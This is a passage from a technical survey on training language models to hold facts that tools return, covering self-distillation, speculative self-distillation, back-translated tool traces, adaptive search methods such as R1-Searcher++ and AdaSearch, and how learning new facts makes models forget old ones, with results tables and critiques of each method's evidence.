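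Closed-book SFT on short answers can also make a reasoning model's responses shorter and less accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical questions whose answers included no written reasoning. SFT cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length, because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way.

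### Who writes the training answers

The self-distillation loss compares the teacher and student at each position in an answer that one of them has written. If the teacher writes the answers, they all contain the right facts, and the trainer can generate them once and reuse them.

The drawback is that the student practices only on the teacher's words, but when people use the model, it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives this as the reason for having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. Suppose the student writes "Tarnholt Ferries is headed by John Smith, who joined the company in". At "John", the teacher assigns a much higher probability to "Marta", so the student gets a useful correction.

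In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used student-written answers to store advice in a model's weights. In one experiment, a small model wrote notes on what it had learned from playing Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Before training, it won 6.3% of games without the notes and 31.4% with the best notes in its prompt. After training, without the notes, it won 35.2% when distilled on teacher-written answers and 38.3% when distilled on its own.

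That comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because Ye and colleagues used forward KL for the teacher-written answers and reverse KL for the student-written ones. They also calculated reverse KL over only the student's most probable tokens. This may be harmless for advice about a game, but it could leave a name like "Quill" out of the calculation.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a more direct test, using the same teacher throughout, on a task that required choosing the right tool call. Training on student-written answers gave better results than either SFT or distillation on the teacher's answers. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

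Much of the training on student-written answers is wasted, however. Once the student has written "John Smith, who joined the company in", the register's entry is little help in predicting the next word, and the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's. Talaei and colleagues measured this on questions about a Wikipedia article. With student-written answers, the gap between teacher and student fell from 1.5–2.0 per token near the beginning to about 0.5 by the 75th token, while with teacher-written answers it stayed higher. Training on the teacher's answers reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens, but levelled off below the score that student-written answers eventually reached.

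### Speculative Self-Distillation

Talaei and colleagues combined the two approaches. In Speculative Self-Distillation (SSD), the student writes the answer by default. Before each token, the method measures how much the teacher's and student's predictions differ, usually with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

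This is zero when the predictions agree and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the teacher writes the next token. In the ferry example, the student might write "Tarnholt Ferries is headed by", the teacher would supply "Marta Quill", and the student would continue. The loss still covers every token in the answer, whichever model wrote it.

The threshold determines what share of the tokens each model generates. At zero, the teacher generates nearly all of them, and above 0.69 the student generates them all. In one set of runs, the teacher's share fell from up to 43% early in training to between 1% and 5% by the end, as the student learned the material.

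The main experiments used Qwen3-4B on three tasks. Two were factual, with questions about an internal memo from an invented company and about a recent cyclone. The third used university-level chemistry questions. In all three, the teacher's extra context was the question with its correct answer, not the memo or the article. In the Tarnholt example, the teacher's context would contain "Who heads Tarnholt Ferries? Marta Quill" instead of the register's entry. This works only if someone has already extracted the answers from the tool outputs.

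| Task | Fewer tokens in the loss than with student-written answers (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Company memo | 48 | −1.35 |
| Wikipedia article | 38 | +0.08 |
| Chemistry questions | 69 | +0.15 |

The accuracy differences are negligible. The two factual tests had 100 questions each, so 1.35 points is about one question. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test questions, which may have given SSD a small advantage because it had two extra settings to tune.

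SSD's saving in compute is smaller than its saving in tokens. On the chemistry task, it matched the best accuracy of student-written training in about 130 minutes instead of 414, which is 69% less time. But it ran the teacher on a second graphics processor, and counting both processors, the saving is closer to 37%.

To see what else the model lost, Talaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions and measured the change on six general benchmarks. One of these, IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format. The last two columns below give the results for IFEval and the average for the other five.

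| Method | Chemistry (%) | Average change, all six | Change on IFEval | Average change, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher-written answers | 65.0 | −6.6 | −25.9 | −2.8 |
| Distillation on student-written answers | 71.0 | −4.5 | −23.4 | −0.7 |
| SSD | 73.5 | −1.4 | −6.1 | −0.5 |

SSD's advantage over student-written answers comes almost entirely from IFEval. On the other five benchmarks, the two were nearly equal, and both lost less than SFT. SSD also used a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the difference, since smaller updates tend to disturb a model less. With the newer Qwen3-4B, the methods differed little in how much the model forgot. *Learning without Overwriting* gives a theoretical argument that self-distillation protects old knowledge better than SFT, but this experiment mostly tests instruction-following.

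Talaei and colleagues also compared SSD with retrieval. For each chemistry question, they searched the training set for four similar questions and added them, with their answers, to an untrained model's prompt. With the better of two search methods, Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%, compared with 66.3% for SSD without any examples. Qwen3-14B scored 58.4% with retrieval and 75.5% with SSD.

The search in these experiments returned other solved questions, which could show the model how to approach a problem but wouldn't normally contain the answer. A search of the company register returns the answer itself, so these results don't show that storing facts in the weights works better than looking them up. The researchers make the same point and don't claim that storing knowledge is better in general.

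### Rewriting tool calls as reasoning

Some tool outputs can be worked out from the request. A model that asks a calculator for 17 × 23 could in principle do the multiplication itself. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this to turn tool calls into ordinary reasoning, a process called back-translation.

They gave GPT-4.1-mini a set of algebra and calculus tools and had it solve about 25,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 11,600 or so traces that ended in the right answer. One problem asks how many circles of radius 3 can touch two circles of radius 1 that also touch each other. For one arrangement, the model sent an equation solver

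$$x^2 + y^2 = 16, \qquad (x-2)^2 + y^2 = 16,$$

and the solver returned the points $(1, \sqrt{15})$ and $(1, -\sqrt{15})$. The trace doesn't show how it got there, so back-translation supplies the missing steps:

1. A translator model receives the tool's name, its description and the inputs, and solves the problem in words. Here it subtracts one equation from the other to get $x = 1$, then substitutes to get $y^2 = 15$.
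2. A judge model compares the result with the tool's output. If they don't match, the translator can retry up to three times. If it still fails, the pipeline keeps the original tool call.
3. Another model merges the steps into one continuous solution that doesn't mention any tools.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the rewritten solutions with SFT and tested it without tools.

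| Benchmark | Change (points) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | +2.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | +1.9 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| AMC | +1.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MATH500 | −4.2 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | −4.4 | 95.5 | 91.1 |

The model improved slightly on the three competition-level tests and got worse by more than four points on the two easier ones. Huang and colleagues think the model learned to overcomplicate simple problems. In one GSM8K question about the combined weight of several animals, it introduced unnecessary variables and mixed up two of the relationships, and its total was off by 10 pounds. The original model added the weights directly and got the right answer.

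Back-translation teaches the model procedures, such as how to solve a pair of equations, and the particular answer $(1, \sqrt{15})$ is of little use afterward. The register is different, because the model can't derive "Marta Quill" from "Tarnholt Ferries" by reasoning. The translator doesn't receive the tool's output, so it would have to guess the name. The judge would almost certainly reject the guess, and the pipeline would fall back on the original call. A trainer could give the translator the name, but the rewritten trace would then just state it, which is closed-book SFT again. Simulators fall between these cases, since a model may be able to learn the pattern behind their outputs without reproducing every calculation. Adapting While Learning, a method for scientific problems, trains on such outputs.

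## Storing some answers and still calling the tool for the rest

The closed-book methods above train a model to answer without the tool. A trainer can also teach a model to memorize the answers it learns easily and call the tool for everything else. A model trained this way might name the head of Tarnholt Ferries from memory but query the register about a company it keeps getting wrong.

After such training, a model may call the tool less often because it has stored more facts, because it has started relying on facts it already had, or because it is guessing more.

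### Adapting While Learning

In *Adapting While Learning* (ICML 2025), Lyu, Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer scientific questions. They built four of their six question sets themselves, on moving objects, diffusion, climate and epidemics, and gave the model simulators for each. For the other two, the public mathematics and science sets MATH and SciBench, the model could write and run code.

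Every training question $x$ comes with a correct series of tool calls $t$. The model makes these calls and then writes a solution $y$ with the results in its context:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, I_t, P_{\text{force}}),$$

where $I_t$ is the information the tools returned and $P_{\text{force}}$ is a prompt that requires tool use. Both $y$ and $t$ can then serve as training targets.

One question is how much the temperature in the Congolese town of Ewo would change in 2068 if carbon dioxide emissions were 25% lower. When the model answered without tools, it wrote that it would need a climate model's output and then picked a wrong option. With tools, it got 27.5227°C with the cut and 27.6925°C without it. The solution used for training states both temperatures as facts, without mentioning a simulator, then subtracts one from the other and chooses the option that matches 0.1699.

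The loss for direct answers is

$$L_{\text{direct}}(D, P) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, P)\big],$$

where $D$ is a set of questions and $P$ is the prompt. This is closed-book SFT, which Lyu and colleagues first apply to every question, with a prompt $P_{\text{no}}$ that rules out tools.

After one pass through the data, they sample several direct answers to each question. If the share of correct answers is above a threshold, the question counts as easy, and otherwise it counts as hard. For hard questions, the target becomes the series of tool calls:

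$$L_{\text{trace}}(D, P) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x, E, P)\big],$$

where $E$ is the set of available tools. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{direct}}(D, P_{\text{no}}) + L_{\text{direct}}(D_{\text{easy}}, P_{\text{free}}) + L_{\text{trace}}(D_{\text{hard}}, P_{\text{free}}),$$

where $P_{\text{free}}$ is a prompt that offers the tools and lets the model choose. Each question therefore appears twice, with these targets:

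| | Prompt that rules out tools | Prompt that leaves the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Direct answer | Direct answer |
| Hard question | Direct answer | Tool calls |

The model keeps practicing direct answers to hard questions, so the trainer can reclassify some of them as easy when it sorts the questions again at the start of the next pass. In an earlier version, the researchers alternated between the two kinds of training, and accuracy on easy problems dropped. They suspect that answers learned under one prompt did not carry over to the other. The combined loss trains easy answers under both prompts.

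| Average accuracy (%) | Four simulator sets | MATH and SciBench | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no tools | 26.4 | 37.8 | 30.20 |
| Before training, tools forced | 64.1 | 44.7 | 57.60 |
| After training, no tools | 66.0 | 46.0 | 59.31 |
| After training, free choice | 75.1 | 48.3 | 66.13 |

After training, the model did slightly better without tools than the original had done with them. However, in the four simulator sets, the simulators also supplied the test answers, so accuracy there measures agreement with the tool. The climate and epidemic simulators are neural networks that approximate slower simulations, so a model could match the simulator's temperature for Ewo and still be wrong. On the two public sets, whose answers don't come from these simulators, training raised accuracy without tools by about 8 points, compared with about 40 on the simulator sets.

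The training and test questions in the simulator sets share templates, with different places, dates and quantities filled in. The diffusion set has five templates and the epidemic set has four. A model can't pass such a test by repeating stored answers, so a model that passes must have learned some pattern that carries over to new inputs.

That pattern may not always be scientific. In several of the printed questions, the four options are evenly spaced, and the gap between them is a tenth of the right answer. For example, a question about population density offers 60, 66, 72 and 78, and the right answer is 60. A model that trained on 1,627 diffusion questions could learn to work out the answer from the spacing. This might help explain why accuracy without tools on that set rose from 20.83% to 75.00%, well above the 61.67% that the original model reached with the solver. It can't explain everything,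 because other questions have unevenly spaced options, and MATH and SciBench have no options.

### Fewer needless calls, more missing ones

To measure how well the model chose between answering and calling, Lyu and colleagues used

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{easy questions answered directly}}{\text{all easy questions}} + \frac{\text{hard questions sent to a tool}}{\text{all hard questions}}\right).$$

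Here an easy question is one the model gets right without tools. A model scores 50% if it either always or never calls a tool. Training raised the average from 51.21% to 63.93%.

The two halves of this measure moved in opposite directions. The model answered 59.47% of easy questions directly, up from 11.01%, but sent 68.38% of hard questions to a tool, down from 91.41%. Without the equal weighting, the overall share of right decisions barely changed, from 66.22% to 67.35%. The model used a tool on 51.72% of all questions, down from 90.96%.

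So training mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. The original model made many needless calls, which took extra time. The trained model made fewer of these but skipped the tool on almost a third of the questions it couldn't answer alone, which usually means missing the right answer. Total accuracy still rose because the model could answer many more questions directly.

Keeping the tool also gave some protection against bad training data. When the researchers added noise to the training solutions, accuracy fell sharply without tools but stayed fairly steady when the model could choose whether to use one, because it sent more of the affected questions to a tool. This protection depends on sorting the questions using correct answers, so it would not work against a tool error that was also in the answer key.

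Lyu and colleagues extended the method to tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a shipping route from Singapore to Dubai that adds as little warming as possible. The model writes several proposals and the simulator scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, then makes the better proposals more likely. This puts the simulator's ranking into the weights, and the training targets needn't include the numbers behind it. When the model proposed epidemic policies without tools, the share of acceptable proposals rose from 17.50% to 41.25%. When it could choose whether to call a tool, the share reached 56.25%, and it made 0.42 tool calls per question instead of 2.80.

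### R1-Searcher++

In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to combine storing and searching for facts that a model can't derive, such as a singer's birthplace. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a Wikipedia search tool and trained it on questions that require several facts.

Training starts with SFT on about 800 of the model's own correct answers, which mark each step as either recalled from memory or searched for. RL follows, with 16 attempts per question. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a badly formatted attempt loses 2. A third part, the group reward, favors correct answers that needed few searches:

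$$R_{\text{group}} = \begin{cases} \min(2\sigma^2,\, \eta) & \text{if the answer is correct and used } t_{\min} \text{ searches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of searches across attempts at the same question, $t_{\min}$ is the fewest searches in any correct attempt, and $\eta$ is a cap, set to 2. Suppose four attempts all correctly name Marta Quill, using 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. The variance is 0.5, so the attempt without a search gets a bonus of 1, which doubles its reward. If all four had searched once, the variance would be zero and none would get a bonus.

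The group reward only affects how often the model searches. To store what the searches return, Song and colleagues add a memorisation loss. They take the correct attempts, extract the retrieved documents, and give these to a second model along with the question. The second model writes out reasoning that reaches the answer without any search. If its answer is right, the reasoning becomes a training target $o_i$ for the main model, which sees only the question $q$:

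$$L_M(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}), \qquad L = -J_{\text{mask}} + 0.1\, L_M.$$

$J_{\text{mask}}$ is an RL objective that leaves out retrieved text, as in Search-R1. The memorisation loss is a closed-book SFT loss, applied alongside the RL objective with a weight of 0.1.

The instructions for the second model present the documents as its own "Activated Knowledge Matrix" and treat any hint that the information came from outside as a "critical failure". A rewrite of the Tarnholt trace would therefore give Quill's name as something the model remembers, without mentioning the register.

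Song and colleagues justify memorising this material by saying that what the retriever returns is "entirely correct". They check only the final answer, so a wrong fact in an earlier step can go unnoticed. In one of their examples, the trained model answers from memory which of two American court cases came first. It picks the expected case but dates *Miller v. California* to 1968, although the Supreme Court decided it in 1973.

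The main results are averages over four question sets, with another language model judging the answers.

| Method | Judged accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher++ | 55.2 | 1.61 |
| R1-Searcher, an earlier method | 52.9 | 2.30 |
| Search-R1 | 48.6 | 3.42 |

R1-Searcher++ used 30% fewer searches than its predecessor and was slightly more accurate, though not on every measure. The older method scored higher on three of the four test sets when answers were graded by word overlap with the reference answer.

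Song and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on two question sets that they hadn't used in training.

| Version | Bamboogle accuracy (%) | Bamboogle searches | MuSiQue accuracy (%) | MuSiQue searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |
| No memorisation loss | 57.2 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 2.09 |
| No group reward | 56.8 | 1.91 | 32.4 | 2.37 |
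| Initial SFT only | 45.6 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.03 |

They conclude from the second row that the memorisation loss turns retrieved content into internal knowledge, but the evidence is weak. Without that loss, the model made only 0.10 more searches per question on one set and 0.03 more on the other. Removing the group reward had a larger effect on searching. The 3.4-point drop in accuracy on 500 MuSiQue questions is more suggestive, but the 2-point difference on Bamboogle amounts to only two or three of its 125 questions.

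The last row shows that a low search count is weak evidence that a model has stored the answers. After the initial SFT, the model searched least of all and got the most questions wrong. During RL, its search count dipped slightly, then rose and levelled off. Storing more facts would tend to lower the count, so the model was probably mostly learning that it needed to search more.

Song and colleagues don't report how the trained model does with search switched off. The only closed-book score in their main comparison, 19.3%, comes from the untrained model. They also don't test the trained model on the documents that the memorisation loss covered, where storage should show up most clearly. R1-Searcher++ therefore has a plausible way of storing facts, but the paper gives no direct evidence of how many it stored.

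### Measuring the decision to search

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to September 2025, describes three other methods that train this decision. FrugalRAG teaches a model an explicit action for ending its search. IKEA gives higher rewards to correct answers that took fewer searches. SSRL has the model generate search results from its own memory during training, and connects it to a real search engine afterward.

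Rewarding low search counts has an obvious weakness, because a model can lower its count by skipping searches it needs. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, measured how often this happens. For each question, they checked whether the model could answer correctly from memory, and compared that with whether it had searched. Precision is the share of skipped searches that the model could afford to skip. Recall is the share of questions answerable from memory on which it did skip the search. They combine the two as

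$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

AdaSearch trains a model to answer questions and to decide whether to search in two separate stages. In the first stage, the model attempts each question under two prompts, one that allows only memory and one that allows search, and RL rewards exactly correct answers under both. In the second stage, the model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the correct decision is to skip the search. RL then trains the model to reason about whether it knows enough and to finish with yes or no. After training, the model makes this decision first and then gets the matching prompt.

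The table shows averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The "search penalty" method gives a correct answer a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each search.

| Method | Exactly correct (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Search penalty | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 47.3 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 54.0 |

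Search-R1 searched on almost every question, which was wasteful but gave the best accuracy. With the search penalty, almost two-thirds of the answers given without a search were wrong. Lin and colleagues describe this penalty as conceptually identical to the one in R1-Searcher++. The comparison is a little unfair, because R1-Searcher++ gives no bonus when every attempt needs the same number of searches, and it also has a memorisation loss. Still, the high error rate is a good reason not to treat fewer searches as a sign of more knowledge.

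AdaSearch made better decisions about when to search and ran 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1, but its accuracy was about two points lower. Its precision was still only 45.1%, so more than half of its skipped searches were mistakes. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, precision was 53.0%. These are small models, and larger ones may judge their own knowledge better.

Another difficulty is that what counts as a needless search changes as the model learns. Lin and colleagues tried a reward based on labels of what the model could answer before RL, and it did worse than AdaSearch. They suspect the labels went out of date during training. AdaSearch makes its labels after the model finishes learning to answer, while Lyu and colleagues re-sort their questions before every pass.

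### Whether RL adds facts or improves recall

Papers on several of these methods report that, after RL, the model answers more questions correctly without searching. RL may have made the model better at recalling facts it already had, which is a simpler explanation than the model having learned what its searches returned.

In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to answer questions such as who designed the aircraft in a photograph. The model could search by image or by text, but a correct answer earned a smaller reward if it had searched. After training, it averaged 54.6% accuracy using about two-thirds of its allowed searches, compared with 51.6% for the original model when it had to search twice for every question.

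On two of the question sets, the share of questions the model answered correctly without searching clearly rose. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better use of internal knowledge. They don't claim that the model stored its search results, which their loss masked and their method never rewrote as training targets. The model's recall may not have improved either. If the original model had searched for things it already knew, stopping those searches would be enough to raise this share.

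For comparison, Lin and colleagues ran RL without any search tool, which gives a cleaner test because no retrieved text can enter the weights. From a baseline of prompting the original models to reason step by step, exact-match accuracy rose from 19.1% to 23.1% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 22.0% to 29.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The only training signal was whether each answer was right.

Part of that gain may come from phrasing. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. They scored the results by exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to a reference answer apart from small differences in form. They also used a looser measure, which has another model extract the answer and then checks whether it contains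 a reference answer.

| Question set | Exact match before (%) | Exact match after (%) | Looser measure before (%) | Looser measure after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On Natural Questions, exact match tripled but the looser measure rose by only 4.2 points, so most of the gain in exact match came from the model learning to give its answers in the expected form. The 4.2-point gain still suggests better recall, since the model had trained only on TriviaQA.

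Ma and Hewitt expected longer, richer reasoning to help the model find facts. For example, thinking about purpose-built capitals might bring Canberra to mind. The reasoning got slightly longer, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, but it didn't look consistently better. Often the trained model came up with the right answer sooner. SFT on the original model's correct reasoning helped less than RL, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA by the looser measure.

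Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that RL improves recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, they trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions immediately, without reasoning or tools. They removed any test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the models could not have learned the tested facts during RL. A language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, which reduces the effect of phrasing on the scores.

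| Accuracy on Natural Questions (%) | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15 | 29.45 | 46.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79 | 25.39 | 36.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42 | 23.67 | 34.12 |

RL improved recall of facts outside the training questions. SFT on the same questions quickly raised accuracy on the training facts but did little for others. RL also helped larger models, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 34.64% to 49.61%.

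To find out where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the model before RL. They looked at the questions this model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. RL fixed about 84% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and 6–13% when it had never appeared.

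Even those last facts may have been in the weights. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance of missing it in all 128 samples is $(1-p)^{128}$. For $p = 0.023$, or about one time in 43, that chance is about 5%. With 16 to 32 tries, the original model did about as well as the RL-trained model did with one or two. By 256 tries, the gap had mostly closed. RL had turned answers that the model rarely gave into its most likely answers.

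RL can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Training only on questions whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples still gave 83% of the full improvement, because some of those answers turned up during the many attempts made in RL, and rewarding them made them more common. But on SimpleQA, where the original models got only 4–5% right, RL brought no meaningful gain because there were too few correct answers to reward.

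A fact that is entirely new to the model is a more extreme case. In the earlier example, the model gave "Quill" a probability of 0.0001 without the register's reply, so its chance of producing the name at least once in 16 attempts without searching is $1 - 0.9999^{16}$, or about 0.16%. The group reward in R1-Searcher++ would almost always go to an attempt that had queried the register, so RL would teach the model to keep querying it. On SE-Bench, RL helped only after closed-book SFT. The memorisation loss might similarly raise the probability enough for RL to start rewarding answers from memory, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

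## What new facts do to the facts a model already knew

To store the name Marta Quill, training has to change weights that the model also uses to recall other facts. After enough of these changes, the model can wrongly answer questions it used to get right. Papers often call these errors hallucinations, a broad term for fluent but false statements. They are also a kind of forgetting, and how much the model forgets depends on which facts it learns and how it learns them.

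### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Measuring this damage requires a record of what the model knew beforehand. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different solved examples. For each prompt, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 by sampling with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

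| Category | Most probable answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither are the sampled answers | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

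They fine-tuned the model on sets of questions that were equal in size but had different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned more unknown facts, roughly in a straight line:

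$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where each $N$ is the number of training facts of that kind the model has learned and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all the known facts gives 40.6%, and learning all the unknown ones as well brings it down to 36.4%.

That drop looks small because the test included many facts the model had never known. When tested only on highly known facts, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on highly known facts still scored 98.4% after 50 passes.

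Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts or replacing their answers with "I don't know". But these remedies work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so they don't help a trainer who wants the register's contents in the weights.

Training on facts that the model partly knows can also weaken its grasp of facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on "maybe known" facts, and about 21% of its highly known facts dropped to a lower category. Some of that was noise, since facts can change category when the same model is tested twice.

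### Confident errors about strangers

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and tracked their learning from the start. As soon as a model began to learn facts about these people, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. With no information about a person, it should have given each birthplace or employer a probability matching how common it was. The model was less confident about unseen people than about people from its training data, but still too confident.

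When the researchers then fine-tuned a model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial collapse. But in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, most of the damage came late in training. The models in the biography study were tiny and trained only on biographies, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to ordinary language models.

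### Learning 8,000 new facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated learning new facts from learning to answer in the right format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts held out of training.

In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers repeated the run without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near its peak, so those facts caused the drop.

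Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out "maybe known" facts. Larger models also forgot facts. After ordinary SFT, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 to 12 points lower on held-out facts than versions trained only on known facts.

### Protecting old facts with self-distillation or freezing

The self-distillation described earlier uses a teacher that can see the source, so the teacher supplies the new fact. Kaplan and colleagues use a teacher that doesn't know the new fact at all. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy as the teacher, and then train on everything with the loss

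$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta).$$

The SFT term trains the student on the new answer. The distillation term penalises the student for moving away from the teacher's predictions on the same training text, so the method needs no copy of the original pretraining data.

It may seem odd that a teacher ignorant of Quill doesn't stop the student from learning her name. In the simplest version of this loss, the two terms balance when the student's probability for a token $v$ is

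$$\pi_\theta(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v = \text{target}] + \lambda\,\pi_T(v)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. With $\lambda = 1$, which the researchers used, "Quill" ends up at about one half, and the other names share the rest in the teacher's original proportions. That is enough to make "Quill" the most likely answer. The researchers also used a temperature setting that changes the exact probabilities but not which answer comes first.

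The other protection they tested was freezing some of the weights. These language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
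| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, no unknown facts | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because it stored almost no new ones. That suits a developer who wants traces to teach only tool use. But it may work less well in larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and avoiding it required training only one of the weight matrices in each attention layer.

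With self-distillation, held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Methods that directly limit how much the weights change did much worse. The best of them, a LoRA adapter similar to the one that stored the tool catalogue earlier, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, a public dataset. With SFT, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. However, accuracy after SFT was only 2.6 points lower than before training, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. Speculative Self-Distillation tested forgetting on general skills, so it has no comparable figure for individual facts.

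### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes of the forgetting. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. New facts might displace old ones because the model has limited capacity. Or learning about one entity might disturb what the model has stored about similar ones.

To test these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a habit of answering or limited capacity, both kinds should do similar damage, because the model has to learn the same number of unknown facts in each case.

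The model learned every new fact, whether the new places had plausible names or random identifiers. Adding a million places with plausible names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while adding up to a million with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depends much more on the name in the question than on the answer.

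With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tested partly random names, made by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
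|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

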